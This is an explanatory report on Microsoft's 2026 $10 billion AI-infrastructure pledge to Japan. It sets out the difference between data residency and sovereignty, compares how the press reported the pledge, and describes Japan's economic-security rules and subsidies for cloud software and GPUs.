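# Microsoft's 2026 investment in Japan as a matter of data sovereignty and economic security

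## What did Microsoft promise Japan in April 2026?

On 3 April 2026 Microsoft announced that it would invest $10 billion, about ¥1.6 trillion, in Japan from 2026 through 2029. The plan combines new computing infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) with cooperation on cybersecurity and training for Japanese workers. Microsoft already had a large business in Japan through Azure, its cloud platform, which lets customers rent computing power and storage in Microsoft's data centres instead of buying their own machines. In 2026 the company put unusual emphasis on where data is kept, saying that Japanese organisations would be able to use AI through Azure while their data stayed in Japan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi welcomed the plan as a matter of "data sovereignty".

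Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, brought the plan to Tokyo on what the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded as a courtesy call. Others at the meeting, shown in a photograph in Channels TV's *Microsoft-Japan* (2026), were Miki Tsusaka, the president of Microsoft Japan; Toshiro Ino, a vice minister of economy, trade and industry; and the chief executives of SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, Microsoft's two Japanese infrastructure partners. SoftBank Corp. is a telecommunications operator. Some reports instead named its parent, the investment company SoftBank Group, as the partner, including the Kyodo story that Bernama carried as *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026). Sakura Internet is a much smaller cloud provider based in Osaka.

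### Location, control and law

Much of the argument about the pledge depends on a few terms that speakers often use interchangeably. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose a hospital in Osaka keeps its patient records in a cloud service and wants an AI model to draft discharge letters. When a doctor asks for a letter, software copies the relevant parts of one record into a request and sends it to the data centre where the model runs. The model produces a draft, which travels back to the doctor's screen.

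That last step, running a finished model to get an answer, is inference. Training comes earlier and makes the model from large amounts of data. Both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The hospital is unlikely to own enough GPUs, so it rents them, quite possibly from a hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that runs cloud computing at global scale. Hyperscalers sell capacity by cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that customers see as a single location. Azure has two regions in Japan, Japan East and Japan West.

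If the hospital picks Japan West and its contract keeps the files there, the records have data residency in Japan, which means they are stored in a named country. But the GPUs that run the model may be in another region, perhaps in another country. If they are outside Japan, a patient's details leave the country for a few seconds each time a doctor asks for a letter, even though the stored file never moves. A promise of residency is therefore much more valuable to the hospital if it covers processing as well as storage.

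If the GPUs are also in Japan and belong to a Japanese company, but a foreign company administers the accounts doctors use to reach them, either company could stop the letters. The Japanese company could unplug the chips, or the foreign one could close the accounts. Operational control is the power to run, change, inspect or switch off the systems that hold and process the data. Here the two companies share it, even though no data cross the border.

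Data sovereignty means that data are subject to a given country's laws and effective control, not merely stored there. The Osaka records fall under Japanese law, but if the hospital's supplier must also obey a foreign government, that government may have its own legal means of obtaining them. Bernama's report from Kyodo uses a looser definition, under which data should be subject to the laws of the country where they were generated, collected or stored. If doctors examine a patient in Osaka and the file is stored in Singapore, both countries' laws should apply under that definition.

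In the English release of its April announcement, Microsoft promised data residency. The phrase "data sovereignty" appears there only in quotations from Takaichi and SoftBank's chief executive.

### Technology, trust and talent

Microsoft divided its commitments into three parts. The technology part starts with an expansion of its own infrastructure in Japan. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press also reported, in *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan*, that Microsoft would reinforce its own data centres there. The technology part also includes an arrangement for SoftBank and Sakura Internet to supply GPU computing through Azure to customers who want a domestic operator to manage the machines. Microsoft named two kinds of customer for this arrangement: makers of robots and precision machinery, and developers of Japanese large language models (the type of AI model behind chatbots).

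The technology part also includes two existing products that Japanese customers can buy. Azure Local is a version of Azure that runs on machines under the customer's own control. It works with an intermittent connection to the public cloud or none at all, so the Osaka hospital could in principle run it in its own basement. GitHub Enterprise Cloud, which companies use to store and share program code, now has an option to keep that code in Japan. Both products are weak evidence of new investment, because Microsoft had expanded Azure Local in February, two months before Smith's visit, and the release doesn't connect either product to a share of the $10 billion.

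In the trust part, Microsoft mainly promised to exchange intelligence on cyber threats with the National Cybersecurity Office and to work with the National Police Agency against cybercrime. On its data-centre website, Microsoft gave the announcement a longer title, with "national security" roughly where the release has "Trust".

Microsoft also places scientific research under trust, which is a little odd. It argued that Japan holds valuable data in fields such as healthcare and materials science, but that its researchers often lack the computing power to use it. The company will therefore start a $1 million grant programme for large-scale AI analysis and simulation, along with a fellowship and AI courses for scientists. The grant programme is the only new commitment in the release with its own price, which is one ten-thousandth of the total. In 2024 Microsoft had offered more for research,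 with $10 million in resource grants over five years for the University of Tokyo and for a partnership between Keio University and Carnegie Mellon University.

Microsoft's best-known promise on talent is to train one million engineers and developers in Japan by 2030, working with the Japanese companies Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank. The online and hands-on courses cover the Microsoft products Azure, GitHub, Foundry (a platform for building AI applications), and the AI assistants GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The courses teach engineers a useful skill. They also benefit Microsoft, because a company such as NEC, which builds systems for other Japanese organisations, will have engineers who know how to build on Microsoft's platform.

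It is not entirely clear who counts towards the million. At the top of the release, Microsoft wrote of "more than one million engineers, developers, and workers" in strategically important industries, but the target further down is one million engineers and developers. Microsoft's separate programme with the Japanese Electrical Electronic and Information Union is to open basic AI courses to about 580,000 workers, after a pilot that began in October 2025. If those workers count towards the million, the five companies need to contribute only about 420,000 people; otherwise, the union programme is additional. Microsoft promised the union members access to the courses, so the number who finish one could be a good deal lower than 580,000.

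Press reports also differ on the training deadline. *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI and cyber defence* (Reuters, 2026) gives 2030, as Microsoft does. *Microsoft commits US$10bil to Japan AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, gives "through 2029". These may well be the same date, if "by 2030" means before 2030 begins. Otherwise, the training could run up to a year longer than the investment.

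Microsoft compared the target with a projection by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry that the country will be short of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the programme would reduce that shortage, because many of the trainees will presumably be engineers who already have jobs, and teaching them new tools can raise their output without adding anyone to the workforce. In 2024 Microsoft promised AI skills to three million people within three years, and by its own count it had helped more than 3.4 million two years later. It did not explain how much instruction a person needs to be counted.

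Microsoft also made smaller promises on talent. It is joining a consortium that trains people for the chip industry on the southern island of Kyushu, and is the first major international technology company to do so. It will offer AI and cybersecurity training there to local governments, businesses and schools, and will support teachers and nonprofit organisations elsewhere in Japan.

### What the announcement leaves out

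Microsoft's English release does not break down the $10 billion by year or among data centres, Japanese partners, security and training. It also lacks the physical quantities that would let an outsider judge what Japan is getting. Data-centre capacity is usually measured in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run, but the release includes no such figure. It also omits the number of GPUs and the sites, so a reader cannot tell whether the new capacity will be near Tokyo, near Osaka or somewhere else.

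Smith gave the best clue to the split in an interview with Bloomberg and the Japanese broadcaster TBS, which The Star carried on 6 April. He said the biggest outlay would go to cloud capacity and new data centres. That is plausible, since courses and information-sharing cost far less than buildings full of GPUs, but "biggest" could mean 50 per cent of the spending or 95 per cent. Smith also said of data centres that "we build them on the basis of clear demand and demand signal", which suggests that the pace of construction will depend on how much Japanese customers buy.

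Microsoft has also not explained whether the $10 billion includes any payments to SoftBank and Sakura Internet, which own the GPUs that they will offer through Azure. It has not said whether the sum includes running costs such as electricity, or how much of the money it would have spent in Japan anyway. Microsoft has two cloud regions in Japan and would have to keep replacing and enlarging its equipment there even without the pledge.

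Microsoft may have published some of these details since, perhaps in Japanese or in the planning papers for a particular site, but no later document with a breakdown is easy to find. As of December 2026, it is safest to treat the division of the money as unknown. Any figure for how many GPUs or megawatts the $10 billion will buy is therefore an outside estimate that depends on assumptions about the split.

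### Comparison with the 2024 pledge

Microsoft had made a similar announcement two years earlier. On 9 April 2024, Smith called on then Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who was on an official visit to Washington, and told him of a new investment in Japan (Prime Minister's Office, *Courtesy call on Prime Minister KISHIDA by Microsoft Vice Chair and President*, 2024). The sum was $2.9 billion over two years. Microsoft (2024) called it the company's largest single investment in its 46 years in Japan, but the new pledge is larger.

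| | April 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $2.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Period | two years | four years, 2026 through 2029 |
| Average per year | $1.45 billion | $2.5 billion |
| What the sum covers | cloud and AI infrastructure | infrastructure, security and training together |
| Training target | 3 million people in three years | 1 million people by 2030 |

Microsoft's new $10 billion pledge is about 3.4 times the earlier $2.9 billion, but it is spread over four years instead of two. Per year, the pledge rises from $1.45 billion to $2.5 billion, which is about 1.7 times as much. The exact ratio depends on the dates used for each plan. In *Accelerating Japan's growth with AI* (2025), for example, Microsoft described the earlier money as improving Japan's infrastructure "by 2025", which would make the first plan a few months shorter than two years and its yearly rate higher. Reasonable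 choices of dates give a ratio between 1.5 and 1.8.

The two totals also cover slightly different things. In 2024 Microsoft committed the $2.9 billion to cloud and AI infrastructure, and listed the training, a new research laboratory in Tokyo and the security work separately. The $10 billion announced in 2026 covers infrastructure, training and security. Infrastructure spending has therefore probably grown by less than the difference between the totals, though only slightly less if training and security take a small share of the new money.

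Some results of the 2024 plan, at least, can be named. Microsoft announced in March 2025 that it would offer high-performance computing with NVIDIA GPUs in Japan from the middle of April. The same month, according to its Azure blog, it opened availability zones in Japan West. These are separate groups of data centres within one region, each with its own power, cooling and network, so a failure in one need not stop the others. The Osaka hospital would have noticed both changes, because the first put more advanced chips for AI in Japan and the second made it less likely that a local fault would cut doctors off from their records.

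Microsoft's pledge averages $2.5 billion a year, which is a large sum for Japan but a small one for the industry. The Star put the Japanese government's support for advanced chips and AI at about ¥1.23 trillion for the fiscal year, roughly three times Microsoft's yearly average of ¥400 billion. It also reported that the American hyperscalers planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026. Microsoft's yearly average for Japan is around 0.4 per cent of that. The company had made similar announcements in Singapore and Thailand earlier in the week.

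Microsoft also changed its vocabulary between the two pledges. The 2024 release is about growth, deflation and digital skills, and does not contain the terms "data residency" or "economic security". In 2026 Microsoft wrote that each of its commitments "maps directly to Japan's growth and economic security priorities".

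## How did foreign press and analysts read the pledge?

In their first reports on Microsoft's pledge, most foreign outlets led with AI infrastructure, data centres, cybersecurity or the share price of Sakura Internet rather than data sovereignty, and neither Reuters nor the French agency AFP used the word "sovereignty". The word came mostly from people in Japan, especially Takaichi and the chief executive of SoftBank Corp. The Japanese news agencies Kyodo and Jiji spread the idea abroad through English stories that foreign outlets reprinted, and a few trade and regional publications then described the whole $10 billion investment as a matter of sovereignty.

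### What each outlet led with

Kim (2026) covered the announcement for Reuters in *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan*. Kim opened with AI infrastructure and cybersecurity cooperation with the government, and didn't explain until the third paragraph that companies and government agencies could keep sensitive data in Japan while using Azure. Kim described this data residency arrangement in plain words, without giving it a grander name.

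AFP wrote mostly about the data centres and the difficulty of building them in Japan, where space is limited and electricity is relatively expensive. Its story, which ran in Nigeria as Channels Television's *Microsoft To Invest $10bn For Japan AI Data Centres* (2026), also mentioned worries about the strain that data centres put on power grids and water supplies elsewhere in Asia. It did not mention where customers' data would stay.

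Bloomberg had more material because it had interviewed Smith. It included his remarks on customer demand and compared the pledge with the American hyperscalers' spending plans, so its story is mainly about a company expanding in a growing market.

The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei gave a similar picture. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) President Smith met with Japanese PM Takaichi on Friday* relayed its report to traders, listing $10 billion for data centres in Japan, along with two local partners and a million trainees. The American business channel CNBC led with the stock market. Its headline, *Japan's Sakura Internet jumps 20% as Microsoft plans $10 billion AI push*, also appears on AllMind AI's automated summary for investors.

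The specialist press was more varied. The Decoder, an AI news site, published *Microsoft is betting $10 billion on Japan's AI future*, a short item with Microsoft as its only listed source. It said Microsoft and its partners would offer GPU services "with all data staying in Japan". That goes a little further than Microsoft's promise of data residency, because a cloud contract can keep a hospital's patient records in Japan while the provider sends billing data or error logs elsewhere.

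*Microsoft Bets $10 Billion to Boost Japan's AI, Cybersecurity*, an article in the cybersecurity publication Dark Reading, summarizes the deal as the latest move by a hyperscaler to "compete for sovereign AI and data centers". Sovereign AI is a loose term for AI whose computing, data, models or operation a country controls to some degree, and people differ on which of these have to be domestic. The word "compete" makes this reading as much commercial as political, since sovereign AI is described as something companies compete to sell.

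Philbert Shih, who covers the data-centre industry at Structure Research, wrote in *Microsoft planning $10b investment in Japan* (2026) of support for "localized computing" through service provider partners. He was describing where the machines will be and who supplies them, and did not address law or control.

| Outlet | Led with | Also stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, by Kim | AI infrastructure and cybersecurity | sensitive data kept in Japan |
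| Bloomberg | money for AI in Japan | customer demand, spending across the industry |
| AFP, in Channels Television | data centres | scarce land, costly power, environment |
| CNBC, in AllMind AI | Sakura's share price | the partnership with SoftBank |
| Nikkei, in Newsquawk | partners and data centres | training |
| The Decoder | Microsoft's largest commitment to Japan | all data staying in Japan |
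| Dark Reading | AI adoption, training, cybersecurity | competition for sovereign AI |
| Structure Research, by Shih | size of the investment | localised computing |
| Kyodo, in Bernama | AI and cloud infrastructure | Takaichi on data sovereignty |
| Jiji, in its fuller version | AI and cloud capacity | important data under domestic management |

### How sovereignty entered the story

In its English release, Microsoft came closest to a claim about sovereignty with the phrase "on Japan's terms". Smith used it to describe the infrastructure Microsoft is building, and the company repeated it twice more without defining it. The examples around it concern location and day-to-day operation: Japanese companies managing GPUs, customers running Azure on their own machines, and program code stored in Japan. "Terms" suggests something stronger, that Japan set conditions and Microsoft accepted them,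 but the release doesn't list any.

In the statement that Microsoft printed, Takaichi first welcomed the investment for its contribution to growth. She then said that the chance to use GPUs from Microsoft's partners, Sakura and SoftBank, through cloud services was "also highly significant", particularly for safeguarding data sovereignty. She did not extend the sovereignty point to Microsoft's own data centres in the statement.

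In Kyodo's story, which Bernama carried, Takaichi's remark was broader, and she called the whole plan "very meaningful" for data sovereignty. She may have spoken more loosely in the meeting than in her written statement, or Kyodo may have shortened her words. The difference matters because of what Smith told Bloomberg about the spending. If most of the money goes to Microsoft's own cloud capacity, the part of the plan that Takaichi singled out in writing may be a small part of the $10 billion, or may lie outside it.

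Other accounts of the meeting give sovereignty less weight. Jiji's only quote from Takaichi, relayed by an official, was that she was delighted by the size of the investment. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan described the courtesy call in one English sentence that did not mention data. In the part of the meeting open to journalists, Smith talked about supporting the Japanese economy.

Takaichi's use of the word also need not mean that she wanted Japan to rely less on American suppliers. Japan's government had made a related commitment at a summit with the United States, and the White House fact sheet lists a "secure and sovereign cloud platform for government data" under defence cooperation. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Japan's Sovereign Cloud Commitment at the U.S.-Japan Summit*, welcomed the commitment as a step toward making Japanese and American defence systems work together,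 though it noted that the fact sheet had no details on next steps. A "sovereign" cloud in this sense would tie Japan more closely to the United States.

Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank Corp.'s chief executive, had a more commercial reason to use the term. He said that customers would be able to reach SoftBank's computing platform from within Azure and so use AI for work where secrecy and "data sovereignty" matter a great deal. SoftBank would be selling that computing, so his statement partly describes a product and the customers who might buy it. His counterpart at Sakura, Kunihiro Tanaka, was more cautious and wrote only of "exploring the potential" for such a service. Neither Tanaka nor Takuya Hirai, a lawmaker who leads a group on digital policy and whose praise Microsoft also printed, mentioned sovereignty. Hirai wrote of competitiveness and cooperation between Japan and the United States.

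Jiji Press made the largest change in emphasis, giving different purposes for the investment in two versions of its report. In one version, *Microsoft to Invest 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026), which the Italian agency Adnkronos ran, the investment is meant to expand AI and cloud capacity and reinforce cybersecurity cooperation. The same wording appeared in Vietnam in Tuoi Tre News' *Microsoft to invest $10bn in Japan* (2026). In the fuller and probably later version, Jiji wrote that Microsoft would expand capacity "so important data can be kept under domestic management". The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reprinted that version.

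"Domestic management" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the data is managed inside Japan or that a Japanese entity manages it. A data centre in Osaka that Microsoft owns and runs would fit only the first meaning. Microsoft's English release mentions domestic operators only in connection with the partners' GPUs, whereas Jiji linked domestic management to the expansion of capacity in general. A reader who took Jiji's sentence in the second sense would conclude that Microsoft was spending $10 billion to put data under Japanese management, which goes well beyond what the company promised in English.

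### The Japanese and English announcements

Some of these differences may come from Microsoft. The company titled its English release as an investment in "AI infrastructure, cybersecurity, and workforce". Its data-centre website has a longer title that looks very much like a translation of the Japanese release's title. This version gives the sum in yen and has "national security" in place of "cybersecurity". It also presents the investment as a way to strengthen Japan's "national power", which the English title does not mention.

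If so, the Japanese term behind "national security" is presumably *anzen hoshō*, the usual one, which also forms part of *keizai anzen hoshō*, or economic security. Economic security covers matters such as supply chains and dependence on foreign firms, so a Japanese reader could take the title to include chips and cloud services, while an English reader would think first of armed forces and spies. "Cybersecurity" is narrower than either reading. The English title presents Microsoft as helping Japan fight hackers, while the longer one links the company's whole plan more closely to the work of the state.

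Several foreign reports attributed details to Microsoft that differ from its English release. Kim reported that Microsoft had linked the plan to Takaichi's aim of growth through strategic technologies "while safeguarding national security", where the English release has "economic security". Kim also named government agencies among the users who could keep sensitive data in Japan, but the English release does not mention them in its passage on the GPU service. AFP quoted Smith as calling the investment a "response to Japan's growing need for cloud and AI services", while the English release quotes him as saying that it would help "meet the country's growing demand".

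CNBC's report described Microsoft's arrangement with its partners as less settled than Microsoft's English release did. TelecomLive's *Japan's Sakura Internet stock price jumps 20%* (2026) reposted what appears to be the report's opening, in which Microsoft had "begun discussions" with Sakura and SoftBank. The release announces a collaboration in which the domestic providers "will offer" computing through Azure. *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI infrastructure* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, is also more tentative than the release, stating that Sakura and SoftBank "are expected to provide" GPUs.

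Reporters in Tokyo most likely translated the Japanese release themselves. There may also have been another text, since *Microsoft to invest US$ 10 billion in Japan through 2029* (2026), from the data-centre publication W.Media, cited an official blog by Smith. In either case, Reuters probably did not invent the reference to national security. Microsoft seems to have given Japanese readers a more political account of the investment than it gave English readers, and perhaps a more tentative account of the partnership.

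### The rise in Sakura's shares

Sakura's shares rose by as much as 20.27 per cent on the day of the announcement, to ¥2,967, according to TelecomLive. AllMind AI reported rises of 1.02 per cent for SoftBank Corp. and 0.22 per cent for its parent, SoftBank Group. Investors evidently thought the news was good for Sakura and had not expected it, since the share price should already reflect expected news.

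The gap between Sakura's and SoftBank Corp.'s share-price gains mostly reflects the companies' sizes. If investors expected the arrangement to be worth ¥20 billion to each partner, that would add 20 per cent to the value of a company worth ¥100 billion, but only 0.2 per cent to one worth ¥10 trillion. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Sakura would have the larger role. SoftBank Corp.'s rise of one per cent is also within the ordinary daily movement of a large telecommunications company's shares, so it might have happened without Microsoft's pledge.

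The 20 per cent rise may understate or overstate investors' enthusiasm. The price and percentage imply that Sakura had closed at about ¥2,467 the day before and rose ¥500, the most the Tokyo Stock Exchange allows in one day for a share that starts between ¥2,000 and ¥3,000. Some buyers may therefore have been willing to pay more. But that was the day's peak, and investors often change their minds about a partnership once they learn the terms.

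The jump in Sakura's share price doesn't show whether the plan gives Japan more control over its data. Shareholders would gain just as much if Azure customers rented Sakura's GPUs only for their price or speed. The jump also doesn't show that the companies had a firm contract, because investors will pay for the chance of one. According to CNBC, investors were reacting to the start of discussions.

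### Evidence for the sovereignty reading

A few news outlets had evidence beyond the announcement. Bloomberg had its interview, Kyodo had the public part of the meeting, Jiji had Smith's remarks to reporters afterwards, CNBC had market prices, and AFP had background on land and electricity. A claim about sovereignty would need evidence about who could switch off the partners' machines, read the data on them or refuse a foreign government's request for it, and none of this reporting provided that. Where the extra reporting bears on Microsoft's aims, it mostly supports a plainer reading than sovereignty. The fuller Jiji story that ran in The Nation reported that Smith hoped to contribute to Japan's cybersecurity, its workers' AI skills and its AI and cloud capacity. In that account, he did not mention the domestic management of data that Jiji had put in its first sentence.

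The clearest example of foreign coverage treating data residency as sovereignty comes from a Philippine newspaper, the Daily Tribune. *Microsoft pours $10B into Japan* (2026) says businesses would get high-performance computing while their data stayed in Japan, and the next sentence connects the plan to demand for "local data sovereignty". The line under the headline describes the infrastructure as "built with sovereignty in mind". The article gives no fact beyond the data's location to support the claim of sovereignty. The step is understandable, because keeping data in Japan does make it easier for Japanese courts and regulators to reach, but location alone does not determine who controls the data.

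MLex made a different mistake when it summarised the plan as establishing domestic data centres to store data locally. Microsoft already had two cloud regions in Japan, so its customers could store data there before April 2026. The plan added the prospect of renting GPUs through Azure from Japanese companies that manage the machines themselves. This is a better argument for the sovereignty reading than local storage is, but most of the reports that used the word "sovereignty" didn't make it.

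The commercial explanation accounts for more of the plan. eWeek's *Microsoft Unveils $10B Plan to Scale AI, Cloud, and Cybersecurity in Japan* (2026) treated Japan as a key market in a global AI race, and Dark Reading described hyperscalers as competing for sovereign AI. The two readings are compatible. Some Japanese customers want a Japanese company to manage the machines their AI runs on, and if Microsoft can't offer that, they may go straight to Sakura, which sells its own cloud services. Selling Sakura's GPUs through Azure would keep those customers on Microsoft's platform.

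Figures from analysts at the market research firm IDC Japan give some indication of how strong this demand is. Hode and Kato (2026), in *成長を導くAIインフラ* ("AI infrastructure that drives growth"), reported that 46 per cent of 1,250 respondents at Japanese companies counted sovereign AI as an important issue or one under consideration. That category is broad enough to include companies that have only put the subject on an agenda. In another IDC survey, of 245 large companies, 30 per cent named digital sovereignty and compliance as an obstacle to installing AI infrastructure. The difficulty of estimating costs and returns was named by 33 per cent, and the same share named a shortage of skills or staff.

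So the demand is real, but it competes with ordinary concerns about money and people. IDC also did not expect it to drive hyperscalers out of the market. Hode and Kato forecast that hyperscalers' spending on AI infrastructure in Japan would grow by 12 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030, compared with 10 per cent for other service providers and 9 per cent for companies that build their own.

Hode and Kato were also more exact about sovereignty than the April press. IDC divides it into six kinds:

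- data: visible data management that complies with the rules
- technical: resistance to outside interference and surveillance
- operational: knowing who runs a system and being able to see how it works
- assurance: keeping data available, portable and resilient
- supply chain: stable supplies, from silicon to electricity, and the skills to use them
- geopolitical: digital policy based on national and economic security

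Microsoft's promise of data residency mainly concerns the first, and its use of Japanese GPU operators the third. IDC also sorted the partnerships between foreign cloud companies and Japanese providers into types. It described Oracle's Alloy as a type in which the Japanese provider holds sovereignty, and put Microsoft Azure under "infrastructure resource provision". That label fits the April announcement, in which the Japanese partners would contribute GPUs to a service that customers access through Microsoft.

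They considered it unrealistic for a company to secure a high level of sovereignty over everything, and recommended "semi-sovereign AI" instead. A company would decide how much control each use needs based on which country's law applies to the data, how sensitive the work is, and what the company can afford. The Osaka hospital might keep patient records on tightly controlled machines in Japan and plan its canteen menus on whichever cloud is cheapest. On this view, Microsoft's plan could be useful to Japanese customers without making their AI fully sovereign.

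By July 2026 Microsoft's staff were also talking about "AI sovereignty", but they meant something different from Takaichi, who had been talking about whose machines process the data. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*, reported that at the AI for Good summit the company's responsible-AI leadership described sovereignty as giving priority to local languages, culture and values in AI systems, rather than building isolated national alternatives. Chang contrasted this with a warning from Stanford about American jurisdiction and with buyers' worries about how much control they keep when they rely on American cloud providers. A model that writes good Japanese and reflects Japanese customs could meet Microsoft's definition while running on a server in Singapore.

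## Why does Japan treat computing infrastructure as a national security asset?

Japan's government treats computing infrastructure as a security matter largely because Japanese companies and public bodies are moving important work onto foreign-controlled cloud services. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explained this concern in its policy on cloud software, *安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023) ("Policy for ensuring a stable supply"), revised in 2024. METI estimated that providers whose main cloud operations were in Japan had only about 30 per cent of the domestic market for basic cloud services (computing power, storage and development tools rather than finished applications), and their share was falling. METI feared that these providers would eventually withdraw from the market, leaving Japan dependent on foreign services even for the data it most wanted to manage itself.

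### Confidentiality, continuity and growth

METI worried that a foreign provider's service could stop and halt its customers' businesses, or that somebody could gain improper access to their data in circumstances Japan couldn't directly control. It also worried about Japanese industry. In an older presentation, METI noted that Japan had 38.6 per cent of the world's mainframe shipments in 2001 but only 2.6 per cent of cloud infrastructure sales in 2020. It warned that the country's trade deficit in computer services could reach about ¥8 trillion a year by 2030, more than Japan spent on imported crude oil in 2021.

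The Japanese government wants to keep data confidential, keep services running, and help Japanese technology companies grow. A policy can easily serve one of these aims without serving the others. If a hospital in Osaka encrypts its patient records and keeps the only key, a foreign cloud provider can store the records without being able to read them, but it can still close the hospital's account. If the hospital keeps a second copy with another foreign provider, doctors can still reach the records after one account is closed, but one more company holds the data. Moving everything to a small Japanese provider would help a Japanese business, but the records would be less safe if that provider had weak security or only one data centre.

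Officials often use the word "autonomy" to cover both confidentiality and continuity, though a cloud that nobody abroad can switch off can still leak data. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry writes of the "autonomous management" of important data. Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security, told the Diet (Japan's parliament) in May 2026 that autonomy was one of three goals of economic security policy. According to the record in the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* ("On the deliberation of the economic security bill"), the others were to make Japan superior or indispensable in some fields and to maintain the international order.

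### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Most of the government's tools come from the Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2022. The panel of experts that advises the government on the law reviewed its four parts in the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026) ("Recommendations for further advancing economic security"):

- critical products: the state helps companies to secure supplies that Japan can't do without, and by December 2025 it had approved 135 plans with subsidies of up to ¥1.44 trillion
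- essential infrastructure: the state examines important equipment, and the companies that maintain it, before operators bring them in
- key technologies: the state pays for research, with a budget of ¥500 billion and 51 technologies on its list
- patents: the state can keep the details of a sensitive invention secret

Cloud computing comes under the rules on critical products. The Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について* (2026) ("Summary of the amendments on supply chains") lists the tests for a "specified critical product". People must need the product to survive, or daily life and the economy must rely on it widely. Japan must depend too heavily on outside suppliers for it, or be in danger of doing so. There must also be a particular need to secure the supply, so that nobody abroad can use the dependence to harm the country. The government designates a product by cabinet order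 if it thinks the product meets these tests.

The government designated "cloud programs" in December 2022, in the same group as semiconductors, storage batteries and liquefied natural gas. The term covers the software that lets a provider's computers process other people's information over a network, but not the data, the building or the chips.

METI's case for the designation is strongest on companies' reliance on their cloud providers. Companies were moving their core systems to the cloud, and METI argued that they couldn't quickly replace one provider's software with another's, because testing the new system is very expensive and some cloud software isn't for sale. It also had good evidence of dependence. Providers without a main base in Japan held about 70 per cent of the Japanese market, and four companies, three American and one Chinese, held about 70 per cent of the world market. METI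 was less convincing on the chance of a cut-off. It described what would happen if a foreign service stopped, but gave no example of a provider cutting off Japanese customers and no estimate of how likely that was. Its case therefore depends on the damage being so large that even a small chance of it justifies some spending.

In 2024 the Diet amended the Economic Security Promotion Act to add port transport to its infrastructure rules, after a cyberattack on the port of Nagoya the year before. In 2025 the government added four products by cabinet order, including drones and satellites, bringing the total to 16. That November, Takaichi ordered a review of the Act. MLex's *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise* (2025) reported that one purpose was to strengthen data security now that cloud services were in wider use.

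The second amendment became law in June 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote Economic Security-Linked Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) had called it the first revision, overlooking the change for ports. The amendment lets the state support services essential to critical products, such as laying undersea cables, and creates a council for officials and companies to share sensitive information. It also lets the state bear the risk of losses in important projects abroad, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) explained. In February Jiji had listed data centres among the projects that might qualify, so the government evidently thinks some computing abroad can also serve Japan's security. The changes take effect in stages, and those on critical products must start by 17 December 2026.

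### Subsidies for GPUs

The critical product is software, but the Act also pays for GPUs. METI reasoned that developers need advanced computers to create the next generation of cloud software, so the computers count as means of production, like machine tools in a factory. In *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), METI added the more direct reason that a constraint on the supply of generative AI services could do enormous damage to the country.

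A company that wants a subsidy submits a plan to METI during a public call. According to METI's December 2023 notice, a committee of outsiders examines the plans before METI decides which to approve and how much to offer. The money comes from a fund at NEDO, a public body that finances energy and industrial technology. According to METI's answers to applicants, the subsidy can cover the computers, their installation and maintenance, and the staff and contractors who run the service, but not orders placed before approval.

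Under the 2024 version of METI's policy, a plan for conventional AI computers had to meet these conditions:

- at least 0.75 exaflops of computing if the service began by September 2025, or at least 7.5 exaflops by March 2028 if it began later
- at least 100 users during the plan
- a main base in Japan for managing the service
- a price below the market rate, to help start-ups
- at least three years of operation

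An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. METI counts the theoretical peak at half precision, a less exact arithmetic that suits AI, so customers get lower speeds in practice.

Most of these conditions promote growth. Low prices and a minimum number of users spread the computing among Japanese developers, who might not otherwise be able to afford it. The rule on management helps with continuity, and so does a rule that a provider must try to expand its capacity if supplies of cloud software fail. Confidentiality gets the least attention. The conditions for computers do not require customers' data to stay in Japan, although a company must protect the technical and business information connected with its plan. They also do not require Japanese chips or shareholders. METI defines a domestic provider by where it does its main development or operation, so a foreign-owned company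 might qualify if it did that work in Japan.

METI approved six plans in the spring of 2024:

| Company | Maximum subsidy |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥50.1 billion |
| SoftBank Corp. | ¥42.1 billion |
| KDDI | ¥10.24 billion |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | ¥7.70 billion |
| Rutilea and AI Fukushima | ¥2.56 billion |
| GMO Internet Group | ¥1.93 billion |

The total is about ¥115 billion, and Microsoft's two partners account for 80 per cent of it. Sakura had also won up to ¥6.8 billion in June 2023, according to Global Trade Alert (2023), a database of trade measures. These are large sums for Sakura, but the six subsidies total about 7 per cent of the ¥1.6 trillion Microsoft pledged.

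METI described Sakura's project only as a GPU cloud service and did not give the number of chips. SoftBank started its subsidised platform in December 2025 with 1,224 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and has designed it to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs and 10.6 exaflops (SoftBank, 2025). If every GPU contributes equally, the first 1,224 provide about 3 exaflops. If SoftBank's plan depended on this platform alone, that would fall short of METI's later threshold. The full system would comfortably exceed it, provided SoftBank measures speed the way METI does.

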